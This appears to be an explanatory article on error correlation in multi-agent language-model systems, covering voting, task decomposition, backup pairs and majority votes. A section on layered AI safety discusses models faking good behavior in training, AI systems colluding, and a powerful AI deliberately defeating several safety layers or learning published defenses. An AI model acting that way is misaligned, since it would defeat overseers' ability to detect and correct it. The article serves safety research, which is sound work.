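Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1-mini twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves. No move went wrong in both runs. This is encouraging but weak evidence that errors are independent, because at an error rate of around one in a thousand, each run contains only about ten errors. Even if a tenth of the errors came from a cause that affected both runs, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that the runs had no errors in common.

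The million-move run was a much stricter test. If errors were independent and equally likely at every move, the first two votes would both be wrong on at most one or two moves. The actual number was much higher when Meyerson and colleagues accepted very long answers and used software to repair badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded such answers.

The reason seems to be that a confused model stays confused. Once an answer passed about 700 tokens, its chance of being wrong rose from around one in a thousand to around one in ten. In one case the model misread the position and then argued with itself until it hit the limit, which was 2,048 tokens at that stage. Such answers are so rare that removing them hardly changes the average error rate, but they matter because they tend to occur on the same moves.

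Move 10,241 took 18 votes to decide. The right answer was to move disk 2, which was on top of the third peg's stack. The position listed that stack from bottom to top, beginning with disk 14, and the wrong answers moved disk 13 onto disk 14 as if disk 14 were on top. Some put disk 13 at the start of the list and others put it at the end, which split their votes between two answers.

For a lead of three to take 18 votes, at least eight must have been wrong. If every vote had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, nobody would expect to see such a move in a trillion runs of the puzzle. The right answer did win, and its lead grew as Meyerson and colleagues drew more samples. They could not explain why a few moves were so much harder than the rest. They suggest rewording the question between votes to make shared errors less likely.

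### When the model is usually wrong

A single move that the model usually gets wrong can make the whole system fail. Suppose the model gets one move right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. Voting until one answer leads by three votes then picks the right move 23% of the time, and requiring a lead of ten lowers that to 1.7%.

*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports moves like this in another puzzle, Checkers Jumping. Red and blue checkers start at opposite ends of a row, with one empty cell between them, and have to swap sides. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump into it over one checker of the other color. With n checkers of each color, the solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, or 195 when n is 13.

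Checkers Jumping is thousands of times shorter than the puzzle MAKER solved, but its moves vary more in difficulty. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to twelve disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most about 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping it was almost always right on most moves, but with twelve or more checkers a side it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. When it failed, it usually chose a legal move but wrote out the new position incorrectly, omitting one red checker from a long row of identical ones. GPT-5.2, a stronger OpenAI model, tended to add an extra blue one.

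Pushkin and Abbé compared three methods, all of which gave the model the strategy in advance. The first took a single answer for each move. The second used MAKER's voting rule with a lead of three but didn't discard suspicious answers. The third was their own method, LEAD.

| Model and checkers per side | One answer per move | Voting on each move | LEAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, 11 | 14% | 76% | 100% |
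| o4-mini, 12 | 0% | 16% | 56% |
| o4-mini, 13 | 0% | 0% | 76% |
| GPT-5.2, 14 | 36% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 15 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 16 | 4% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, 17 | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3-235B, 14 | 0% | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3-235B, 16 | 0% | 0% | 60% |

With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle 96% of the time when each side had sixteen checkers but never when each side had fifteen, although the sixteen-checker puzzle takes more moves. The number of moves matters less here than whether the model keeps making the same mistake on one of them. More votes do not help with such a move, because the wrong answer wins the vote. Pushkin and Abbé doubt that MAKER's rule for discarding answers would solve the problem, since a model can be consistently wrong without showing any sign of confusion.

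LEAD first has the model generate the next move several times. If all the answers agree, it accepts that answer. If they differ, it has the model write out the next eight moves, once from the current position and once from the position before it. It discards any sequence that contradicts the move already made, counts each remaining sequence's prediction for the disputed move as a vote, and repeats the process until one prediction leads by three votes.

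Starting earlier helps because a move that is hard at the start of an answer can be easy in the middle of one. With fifteen checkers a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest move right 50% of the time when it started there, 74% when it started one move earlier and 100% when it started two moves earlier. Both parts of the remedy matter. With thirteen a side, o4-mini's success rate fell from 76% to 28% when Pushkin and Abbé removed the look-ahead, and to zero when they used only one starting position.

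LEAD still accepts a wrong answer if all the initial answers agree on it. In the two hardest cases, GPT-5.2 with seventeen checkers and Qwen3 with sixteen, this would have brought success close to zero, so Pushkin and Abbé raised the number of initial answers to 70 to make it likely that at least one would differ. A solution with GPT-5.2 then took about 44 million tokens, 21 times as many as plain voting. Combining different models might take fewer tokens, since the models they tested had trouble with largely different moves.

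Mathematical work on error correction does not yet cover this kind of failure. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) adapts the theory of codes that protect digital messages from noise. Its results cover agents that give no answer, checks that return no verdict and messages that get lost, but explicitly exclude confident wrong answers and failures that occur together.

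### Reliability amplification

The idea of correcting errors throughout a long chain of AI decisions predates today's language models. In 2016 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend), was studying how to build a powerful system from many copies of a weaker one. CeSIA, a French AI safety center, explains that such a system can do more than a single copy but is less reliable because it is a chain of decisions.

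"Reliability amplification" is Christiano's name for turning a system that usually behaves well into one that does so much more reliably. He proposed taking three copies, letting them discuss the problem and each suggest an action, and then having them vote on which suggestions they approve of. If the copies misbehave independently, this helps for the same reason as any two-out-of-three vote.

Christiano saw obstacles that do not arise in the Towers of Hanoi, where each step has one right move and the position of the disks contains everything the next call needs. Many real decisions have more than one good answer. If there are 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies cannot agree on which good one to choose, voting does not reduce the 1% chance of the bad one. A copy may also choose an action as part of a longer plan. If that copy fails later, the others cannot take over unless they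 share the plan.

Christiano also distinguished between chance failures and inputs that make failure likely. *Universality and security amplification* illustrates chance failures with a person who has a destructive urge on one day in a million. In a large group of such people, two are very unlikely to have the urge on the same day, so the others can keep the group on course. An input that affects them all in the same way removes that protection. Christiano used the term "security amplification" for making such inputs rarer or harder for an attacker to find. MAKER's voting deals with chance failures, but the hard moves in Checkers Jumping are inputs that make failure likely, even though no attacker chose them.

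### How finely to cut a task

MAKER does best with single moves, and LEAD does better by sometimes looking at eight together. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, calculate the best size for each piece from two effects. An agent makes more errors as earlier steps fill its context, but each handoff to a fresh agent can lose information.

Suppose that every earlier step in the context adds a to the chance of an error at the next step, and that every handoff causes a failure with probability h. If each agent handles m steps, the growing context adds about a × m/2 to the risk per step, and the handoffs add h/m. The sum is smallest when

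m = √(2h/a)

In Anchan and Sen's example, agents check a ledger one transaction at a time. Each earlier transaction adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an error, and each handoff fails 2% of the time. The best number of transactions per agent is √20, or between four and five. Each agent should handle just one transaction if handoffs never failed, and one agent should do the whole job if a longer context didn't increase errors.

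Voting within a step cannot recover information that an earlier handoff lost. If each handoff had a 2% chance of losing needed information, a hundred single-step agents would succeed at most 14% of the time, even if they made no other errors. A million-step task needs handoffs that fail no more than about once in a million. MAKER achieves this because each call passes the complete position to the next, and the vote covers the position as well as the move.

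Anchan and Sen tested their model on a ledger task with GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. They measured the two drawbacks in separate runs and predicted that agents handling five transactions each would start to beat a single agent once the ledger reached ten transactions. The divided system won at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with success rates within nine percentage points of the predictions. They ran nothing shorter than 20 transactions, so the predicted switching point remains untested.

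Santos (2026), in *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination*, divided a task closer to office work among different numbers of agents. The task was to determine the value-added tax on a sale, often across a border, which takes five decisions: the kind of product, which country's rules apply, the rate, whether an exemption applies, and whether the seller or the buyer has to account for the tax. Santos assigned these decisions to one, two, three or five agents, kept the model, tools and checks the same, and ran each arrangement five times on 40 invented cases.

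One agent got 72% of the cases right, teams of two and three each got 83%, and a team of five got 77%. A separate single agent, working without the program that coordinated the others, got 75.5%. The pattern of errors also fits the idea that a moderate split is best. A single agent often chose the wrong country, while with five agents, 39 of the 46 errors first appeared in the last decision, where one agent had to combine all the others' work.

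Forty cases are too few to establish this pattern. The 95% confidence interval for the advantage of two agents over five agents is −0.5 to 12.5 percentage points. For two agents over one agent, it is 1 to 21 points, but that difference is not statistically significant after correcting for the study's four main comparisons. Two agents also used more text than one. When Santos gave the uncoordinated single agent a longer prompt to make up for this, it reached 76.5%, and the remaining gap could be due to chance. Santos estimates that a study would need about 90 cases to detect effects of this size reliably.

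In a second part of the trial, Santos replaced one correct intermediate record with a false one in the right format. Accuracy fell from 83% to 34.5% with two or three agents, and from 72% to 40.5% with one coordinated agent. These effects were large enough to show up even in a small sample. The automatic checks tested the records' format and consistency, and later agents treated any record that passed as fact. The intervals for the two drops overlap, so the trial doesn't show whether more agents make this problem worse. By contrast, when an agent timed out or a tool briefly stopped working, every arrangement recovered by retrying.

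The best size of the pieces also changes as models improve. By late 2026 the strongest single agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the models that went wrong after a few dozen puzzle moves in 2025 are a poor guide to what an undivided system can do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated set of measurements from a nonprofit research group, estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and relates that time to an agent's chance of success. Agents can correct their own mistakes in many of these tasks, so a long time horizon does not imply a long run of flawless steps. But if newer models handle long contexts better, Anchan and Sen's formula gives each of them more steps, and some handoffs that helped in 2025 now do more harm than good.

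## Two language models on one task: how often they fail together

MAKER drew all its votes from one model, which worked because that model's errors were mostly random. A designer who adds a second model to check or back up the first usually wants it to be right on the inputs that the first gets wrong every time. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often this happens by giving 18,000 small office tasks to pairs of agents and varying how much the two agents had in common.

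### The experiment

The tasks came from retail and finance, and included adding up an order, applying a refund policy and checking a payment against a limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and each had its own list of rules to satisfy. Ordinary code checked whether their work satisfied the rules, since a language model acting as judge might have missed the same errors the agents did. Bhardwaj and colleagues preregistered the experiment by recording their hypotheses, sample sizes and main analysis before collecting any results.

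The first agent always ran Mistral Small, a fairly small model from the French company Mistral. The second agent ran the same model on 6,000 tasks, Mistral's smaller Ministral 8B on another 6,000, and Google's Gemma 3 12B on the last 6,000. The overlap in the table is the number of tasks both agents failed, divided by the number at least one failed.

| Second agent | First fails | Second fails | Both fail | At least one fails | Overlap |
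|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 39.4% | 37.2% | 36.3% | 40.3% | 90.0% |
| Different model, same company | 39.3% | 50.8% | 38.2% | 51.9% | 73.6% |
| Different model and company | 37.9% | 36.9% | 33.1% | 41.7% | 79.4% |

If the two copies of Mistral Small had failed independently, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks. They both failed on 36.3%.

Mistral Small's failures overlapped less with those of Ministral 8B, from the same company, than with those of Gemma, from a competitor. Ministral 8B was also a weaker model, and it failed alone on 757 tasks, compared with 225 for Gemma. Such failures lower the overlap without making the model a better backup. Mistral Small and Ministral 8B failed together slightly more often than two copies of Mistral Small did.

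Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore also calculated an odds ratio, which is less sensitive to how often each agent fails. It is the odds that the second agent fails when the first does, divided by the odds that it fails when the first succeeds. If the agents fail independently, the ratio is one. It was about 784 for the two copies, 131 when the second agent was a different model from the same company, and 107 when it was a model from another company. The drop from 784 is statistically significant, but the difference between 131 and 107 could be due to chance. The researchers had predicted that changing the company would reduce the dependence further, but they report that this prediction failed. They also disclose that they gave the odds ratio priority only after seeing the results.

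The handoff could explain some of the overlap, because an agent that receives bad work is more likely to fail. In a smaller experiment, three agents worked on each task without seeing each other's output. Two of them always ran Mistral Small, and their overlap was 83% to 85% whichever model the third ran. Two copies of a model can therefore fail together about this often without a handoff.

The experiment provides weaker evidence about the effect of using models from different companies than about the effect of using two copies of the same model. It tested only one substitute from the same company and one from another, and the substitutes differed in ability as well as origin. The models were also small and failed often. A further test used xAI's stronger Grok 4.5 as the first agent and kept Mistral Small as the second. Grok failed on only 33 of 1,901 tasks, and Mistral Small failed on all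 33 and on 80 others. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed together on about two tasks. However, Grok again handed its work to Mistral Small, so some of the 33 joint failures may have occurred because that work was bad.

### Worse backups, better chains

Overlap has opposite effects on backups and chains. For any two parts,

backup failure + chain failure = p₁ + p₂

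because an input on which both parts fail counts once in each term on the left, and an input on which only one fails counts once, in the chain's. If the parts' own failure rates stay the same, each percentage point that overlap adds to the failure rate of a backup pair comes off the failure rate of a chain. When both parts fail with probability p and the overlap is J, the backup pair fails with probability 2pJ/(1 + J) and the chain with probability 2p/(1 + J). The next table gives the results for two parts that each fail 10% of the time.

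| Overlap | Backup pair fails | Chain fails |
|---|---|---|
| 5.3% (independent failures) | 1.0% | 19.0% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 13.3% |
| 90% | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

At 90% overlap, the second part costs as much as the first but lowers the failure rate only from 10% to 9.5%. In a chain, the same overlap means the second step adds almost no risk.

The 90% figure comes from agents that failed nearly 40% of the time, and the failures of more reliable agents may overlap less. If the odds ratio stayed at 784 when each agent failed 10% of the time, the overlap would be about 82%. The backup pair would then fail 9.0% of the time, still nine times as often as if the agents failed independently.

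Bhardwaj and colleagues' agents formed a chain, since the task succeeded only if both agents did. Multiplying the reliabilities of the two copies gives a success rate of 38.1%, but the chain actually succeeded 59.7% of the time. An engineer who assumed the agents failed independently would have greatly underestimated the chain's reliability, and would have greatly overestimated the reliability of a system that used the same two agents as backups for each other.

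Many systems include both successive steps and a backup. For example, one agent writes and another reviews, and both are often the same model with different instructions. The reviewer is a backup because an error gets through only if the writer makes it and the reviewer misses it. If the models are about equally good at the work, shared errors do the least harm when one model handles the successive steps and a different one does the review.

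### Evidence from other models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models, mostly using their multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards. On a leaderboard called Helm, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, with 349 models and usually more answers to choose from, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

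This differs from the overlap in the handoff experiment. Tieman and Markou (2026) show in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* that multiplying the overlap by the same-answer rate gives the chance that both models give the same wrong answer when at least one is wrong. With an overlap of 80% and a same-answer rate of 60%, that chance is 48%. The distinction matters for systems that compare answers, because two identical wrong answers look like confirmation.

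Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, by about seven percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and two on Helm. More accurate models also agreed more when they were wrong, even if they had different makers and designs, possibly because good models mostly miss questions with a very tempting wrong answer. Some answer keys may also be wrong, and *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) lists flawed questions among the possible causes of shared errors. Accurate models make fewer errors, so agreeing on a larger share of them doesn't necessarily mean that they fail together on more questions.

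Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which up to 20 firms ranked the same applicants and each interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were unrelated, only 0.3% of people who applied to 20 firms would get no interview. When each firm used a language model picked at random, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every rejection was necessarily an error, but applying to more firms helped much less than it would have if the rankings were unrelated.

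Choosing models from different companies still seems to make their errors only slightly less correlated. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The correlation is zero if two models' errors are independent and one if the models fail on exactly the same questions. On a mix of easier tests, it averaged 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.46 for models from different companies. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

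*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) examined models that judge which of two answers is better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Gemini. The correlation between leading models and open-weight ones, which anyone can download, was only 0.07. The contrast was less clear in a second test, in which models judged the safety of answers.

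A lower correlation is useful only if it doesn't come at the cost of accuracy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, separate the two effects with the formula

probability that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ (rho) is the correlation. If two models each fail 10% of the time, lowering ρ from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint failures from 4.2% to 3.3%. Leaving ρ at 0.36 and halving both failure rates reduces them to 2.0%.

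Those two correlations are the averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured within and between model families. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether claims were true, and read the judgments from the models' internal activity. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell only slightly, from 9.8% to 8.9%, when the models came from different families instead of the same one. With another method of reading the activity, the share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a designer who tests particular pairs can gain far more than one who picks models from two companies without testing them.

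Tieman and Markou suggest a way to find promising pairs of models before testing them. They collected answers from 38 models to the same open-ended prompts and measured how much space they saved by compressing two models' answers together instead of separately. This measure detects similarities in how the text is put together, beyond its length and mix of characters. On all ten benchmarks, models that differed more by this measure chose the same wrong answer less often, even when their answers were equally similar in meaning. The relationship was modest, with an average correlation of −0.22, so the measure can narrow the candidates but can't replace counting joint failures.

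### What an engineer can still guarantee

Counting how often two parts both fail is enough to predict how they will do on similar tasks, whether as a backup pair or as a chain. For larger groups, data on pairs are not enough. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, and all of them failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model that used only the correlations between pairs predicted 2.1%. The format of the questions also affects how often every model fails. Chen gave a large group of models 79 science questions in multiple-choice form, and at least one model got each question right. When the models had to write their own answers, all of them failed on ten of the questions. Some model in a large group is likely to guess right when there are only a few options.

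An engineer who wants to guarantee a chain's reliability without assumptions could use the general lower limit. For Bhardwaj and colleagues' two copies, that limit is a success rate of 23.4%, far below the 59.7% the copies achieved. For four agents that each succeed about 60% of the time, as most did in these experiments, the limit is zero.

Another option is to fit a statistical model of the dependence to test data, then use the model to calculate the chain's reliability. Bhardwaj and colleagues show how this can go wrong with an example of three parts. Each part succeeds 60% of the time, and any two both succeed 46.5% of the time. Under a common model of dependence, the one-factor Gaussian copula, all three succeed 39.2% of the time. But the same figures also fit a case where all three succeed only 33.0% of the time, exactly two succeed 40.4% of the time, all three fail 26.5% of the time,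 and no part ever succeeds alone. An engineer who has measured only single parts and pairs cannot tell the two cases apart.

More data makes the mistake worse. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated engineers who faced the second case, fitted the common model and reported a lower limit on reliability meant to hold 95% of the time. The true reliability was at or above that limit 36% of the time with 250 observations, but only 1% of the time with 2,000. Extra data shrinks the margin the engineer allows for chance variation, so the reported limit rises toward 39.2% while the true reliability stays at 33.0%. When the common model was correct, the limits held about 95% of the time at every sample size.

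Their method uses measured joint outcomes and makes no assumption about how failures depend on each other. Four agents can succeed or fail in 16 different patterns, and the test results restrict how likely each pattern can be. For example, the probabilities of all the patterns in which agents 1 and 2 both succeed must add up to that pair's measured success rate. The method then computes the lowest possible probability that all four agents succeed, given the measurements and an allowance for chance variation.

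Bhardwaj and colleagues applied this to four copies of Mistral Small on 717 tasks. Using only the results for single copies and pairs, they could guarantee that all four succeed on at least 24.6% of the tasks. Adding the results for each group of three raised this minimum to 41.2%. All four actually succeeded on 53.3%.

In this example, it would have been easier to count the tasks on which all four copies succeeded, since all four had worked on the same tasks. That count would have given a floor of about 50%. The harder method is useful when a company has tested overlapping groups of parts but never the whole system. Each added part doubles the number of patterns, so the method is impractical for a chain of fifty. A guarantee of this kind holds only for the tasks, model versions and arrangement that the engineer tested, so any model update invalidates it.

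Measuring how often two models fail together also requires knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly avoid this by giving both models a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If both models accept both claims, they must share an error, because one of the claims is false. In their tests, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the check proved without an answer key that at least 11% were. It cannot detect errors where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one.

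### Ten layers of safety

Some AI developers plan to guard against their systems' most dangerous failures with several safety measures, each meant to be sufficient on its own, so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. This principle, called "defense in depth", comes from nuclear and other safety engineering. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, note that both Google DeepMind and OpenAI appeal to it. Dung and Mai calculate that ten independent measures that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion cases. If the ten always fail under the same conditions, they all fail together 10% of the time and so protect no better than a single measure.

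Even a small share of common-cause failures removes most of the benefit of adding layers. Suppose ten layers each fail 10% of the time, and a tenth of each layer's failures come from a condition that makes all ten fail. The beta-factor model then gives an overall failure rate of about 1%, the same as for two independent layers.

Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended, to see which conditions might make several of them fail. Three fit easily into current training. The first is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they prefer. The second, AI feedback, replaces some or all of the human raters with a model that applies written principles. The third, weak-to-strong training, uses a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. Among the other four, debate has two AI systems argue opposite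 sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and changes patterns inside a model that are linked to traits such as dishonesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Iterated amplification is Christiano's plan to build a strong system from many copies of a weaker one.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail under it |
|---|---|
| Developers are unwilling or unable to pay the cost of safety | Scientist AI, iterated amplification; debate unclear |
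| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering |
| AI systems collude with each other | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate; Scientist AI unclear |
| Narrow training on bad behavior makes a model misbehave broadly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
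| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate |
| Good behavior learned in training does not carry over to new situations | All except Scientist AI |

The three techniques that fit current training share almost all their weaknesses. Even if a developer uses all three together, five of the seven conditions could defeat every one of them. Dung and Mai's explanation is that the techniques all adjust a model that has already acquired most of its abilities and all need a supervisor who can tell good work from bad.

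Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. It identifies possible common causes of failure but doesn't estimate how often they would occur. Some entries in their table are debatable. For example, the table lists neither deception nor collusion as a problem for iterated amplification, although their text says that the AI systems working on different parts of a task may be prone to both.

They conclude that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails under the same conditions as the others. In the ten-layer example, if a common cause makes all ten layers fail 1% of the time, an eleventh layer with the same weakness doesn't lower that rate. An eleventh layer that fails 30% of the time, but independently of the others, cuts it to 0.3%.

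Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering, because the only weakness in the table that the two techniques share is that good behavior may not carry over to new situations. That problem affects six of the seven techniques, so they also make it a separate priority. They consider Scientist AI promising but too costly for companies that are racing each other, and suggest public funding. They argue that developers should proceed more cautiously until there are techniques whose failures are less correlated.

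Defenders of layered safety can answer that the comparison leaves out many of the layers. Dung and Mai looked only at ways of designing and training a model, not at monitoring, safety tests and other controls that could limit the damage if training fails. They agree that these controls are promising additions because they work so differently from the methods they compared. Layers also don't have to be independent to be worth having. A set of backups never fails more often than its most reliable member, so an extra layer cannot make things worse unless it weakens another layer or makes people careless.

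A harder problem is that an intelligent system might deliberately defeat several layers at once. *The solution to alignment is many not one* (2023), an essay in favor of layered safety, concedes that a powerful enough AI could do this, but gives two reasons to doubt that it would succeed. The AI would not know exactly which defenses it faced, and could not find out without risking an alarm. Some layers would also limit its abilities, for example by restricting its memory or computing power, making it less able to attack the others.

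The argument from limited abilities is the better of the two arguments. A layer that weakens the attacker lowers the failure rates of all the other layers. Calculations that assume fixed failure rates leave out this benefit. Secrecy is less dependable because developers publish many of their safety methods, and a model can learn about them from its training data. Secrecy also doesn't prevent failures that happen without an attacker, such as when good behavior doesn't carry over to new situations.

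Experiments with real safeguards suggest that the benefit of adding another one depends on the threat. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) combined two very different safeguards: removing dangerous material from a model's training data, and "circuit-breaking", which trains a model to disrupt its own internal processing of harmful requests. Adding circuit-breaking to the filtered model made it more resistant to prompts that contained worked examples and to attacks on its internal activity, but helped slightly at best against attackers who retrained the model to undo its safeguards.

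## Three models and a majority vote on chemical hazard labels

Backups are useful only if the system can choose the right output, and many systems choose by majority vote. Tunctürk and colleagues tested such a vote on a task with official answers, finding the hazard codes that the European Chemicals Agency lists for each substance, such as H225 for a highly flammable liquid. In the system they studied, one agent finds a substance's page on the agency's website, another turns the page into images, and a third reads the codes from the images.

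Three models filled the reading role: OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open-weight model. Each model read saved pages for nine substances, including acetone, nicotine and paracetamol, ten times each. A run counted as correct only if its list of codes matched the official one exactly. The vote kept every code that a majority of the models reported. Because all three read the same saved pages, the trial leaves out mistakes by the earlier agents, which a vote among the readers could not correct.

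No model failed on the two substances that have a single code. The models differed widely on the other seven, which have several codes each.

| Reader | Failed runs | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 70 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7 of 69 | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 30 of 70 | 42.9% |
| Majority vote | 1 of 70 | 1.4% |

### Outvoting the best model

If GPT-5-mini, the best of the three models, never fails, a majority vote can go wrong only when Gemini and Qwen both fail. If their failures were independent, that would happen in 0.101 × 0.429 = 4.3% of runs. This is less than half of Gemini's failure rate and about a tenth of Qwen's, so voting protects a designer who might have picked the worst model. A designer who would have picked GPT-5-mini anyway would see more failures with the vote.

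GPT-5-mini may sometimes fail on other substances. If it fails with probability p, independently of the other two models, the two-out-of-three formula gives the vote a failure rate of 0.043 + 0.443p. The vote then fails less often than GPT-5-mini alone only if p is above 7.8%.

In the trial, Gemini and Qwen never failed on the same run. All of Gemini's failures were on one substance, and Qwen's were on three others. With seven substances in total, the chance of no overlap would be four in seven even if the failures were unrelated, so this is only weak evidence that the two models tend to fail on different substances. The calculation of the vote's failure rate also assumes that the vote fails whenever two models fail. This generally overstates the risk, because two models that omit different codes don't outvote the third on either code.

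The vote failed once, on acetone, when Google's service kept returning an error and left only GPT-5-mini and Qwen to vote. With two voters, a majority requires both, so the system dropped a code that GPT-5-mini had reported but Qwen had omitted. For that run, the vote had become a chain, in which one model's omission was enough to cause a failure.

If the fallback had kept every code reported by either remaining model, it would have given the right answer, because every error in the trial was an omission. Applied to all three models, the same rule would have made no mistakes in the trial. However, it would also let a single model add a false warning by inventing a code.

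### When the combining rule fails

In the acetone run, the combining rule caused a failure that its best voter would have avoided. The system's failure rate is v + (1 − v)F, where v is the rule's own failure rate and F is that of the vote among the models, so no number of models can push the system's rate below v. If v is 5% and F is the 4.3% calculated above, the system fails 9.1% of the time, almost as often as Gemini alone. If v is 6.1%, the vote has no advantage over Gemini.

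Tunctürk and colleagues tried several values of v instead of measuring it, and reported a range for each failure rate to allow for different starting assumptions about the models. For a workload in which 80% of substances have several codes, the system's failure rate is between 8.3% and 10.8% if the voter failure rate is 5%. The range is 8.2% to 12.6% for Gemini and 0.05% to 3.6% for GPT-5-mini.

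These ranges are probably too narrow, because ten readings of one page are not ten independent tests. The researchers also chose the nine substances for convenience. A model that fails on 35% of such substances would still have a 5% chance of getting all seven of the harder ones right. When the researchers counted substances instead of runs, the ranges became 0.4% to 34% for GPT-5-mini and 4.8% to 41% for the vote calculated from the separate models, so the trial cannot establish whether voting is better or worse than the best model on this task. The codes are also public, so the models may have reproduced some from training data instead of reading them from the page.

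### The jury theorem and the commonest answer

People who expect larger votes to be more accurate usually rely on the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Under its conditions, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists those conditions: there are two options, every voter picks one, all voters are equally accurate, each is right more often than wrong, and they err independently. The models that read the hazard labels were clearly not equally accurate, and language models rarely err independently.

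With more than two possible answers, the usual rule is to take the most common one. A model that is right only 40% of the time can then win the vote if its wrong answers are spread across several options, but it will lose if one wrong answer comes up 45% of the time. More votes make either outcome more certain. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on three fifths of the questions. On the rest, it is right 30% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the other 70%. A single attempt is right 60% of the time overall. A very large vote is also right 60% of the time, because it gets all the easier questions right and all the harder ones wrong.

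*Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports this pattern in 13 open-weight models, tested in teams of up to 30 copies. On school mathematics problems, a single copy was right 34% of the time, and at least one of 30 copies was right 54% of the time. Yet going from two copies to 30 raised the vote's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. Most of the models had to answer before explaining their reasoning, which lowered their scores. The two that reasoned first gained 2.8 and 7.2 points from voting, averaged over five tests, so voting works better when the attempts can take different routes to an answer.

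### The effective number of voters

A standard formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, expresses how much correlation shrinks a group. The share of N voters who are wrong fluctuates from question to question. If the correlation between any two voters' errors is ρ, the variance of that share is (1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N times the variance of a single vote. For n independent voters it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives

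effective number of voters = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Nine voters with a correlation ρ of 0.3 count as 9/3.4, or about 2.6, independent voters. Adding more voters of the same kind cannot raise that number above 1/ρ, or about 3.3. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) applies the formula to repeated attempts at competition mathematics and rejects giving each attempt a different strategy as a remedy for the correlation.

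*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the main test, the models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the label chosen by most of 100 people was taken as correct. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent voters. The panel was right 72% of the time, compared with about 94% expected from nine independent voters with the same error patterns. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, but even where at least 80 of the 100 people agreed, the nine models were equivalent to only 2.7 independent voters.

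The effective number of voters describes how much the vote share fluctuates, but it does not determine whether the vote beats the best single voter. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a panel of 21 judges of product data had an effective number of only 2.6, yet it outperformed each judge. Results from several tasks suggest that differences in accuracy between voters also matter.

| Task | Voters | Best single voter | Majority vote |
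|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard codes, several per substance | 3 models | 100% | 98.6% |
| Sentence pairs, main test | 9 models | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Sentence pairs, second test | 9 models | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation | 9 models | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Colombian law | 15 models | 90.5% | 84.3% |
| Mathematics and knowledge questions | 5 models | 86.8% | 83.2% |
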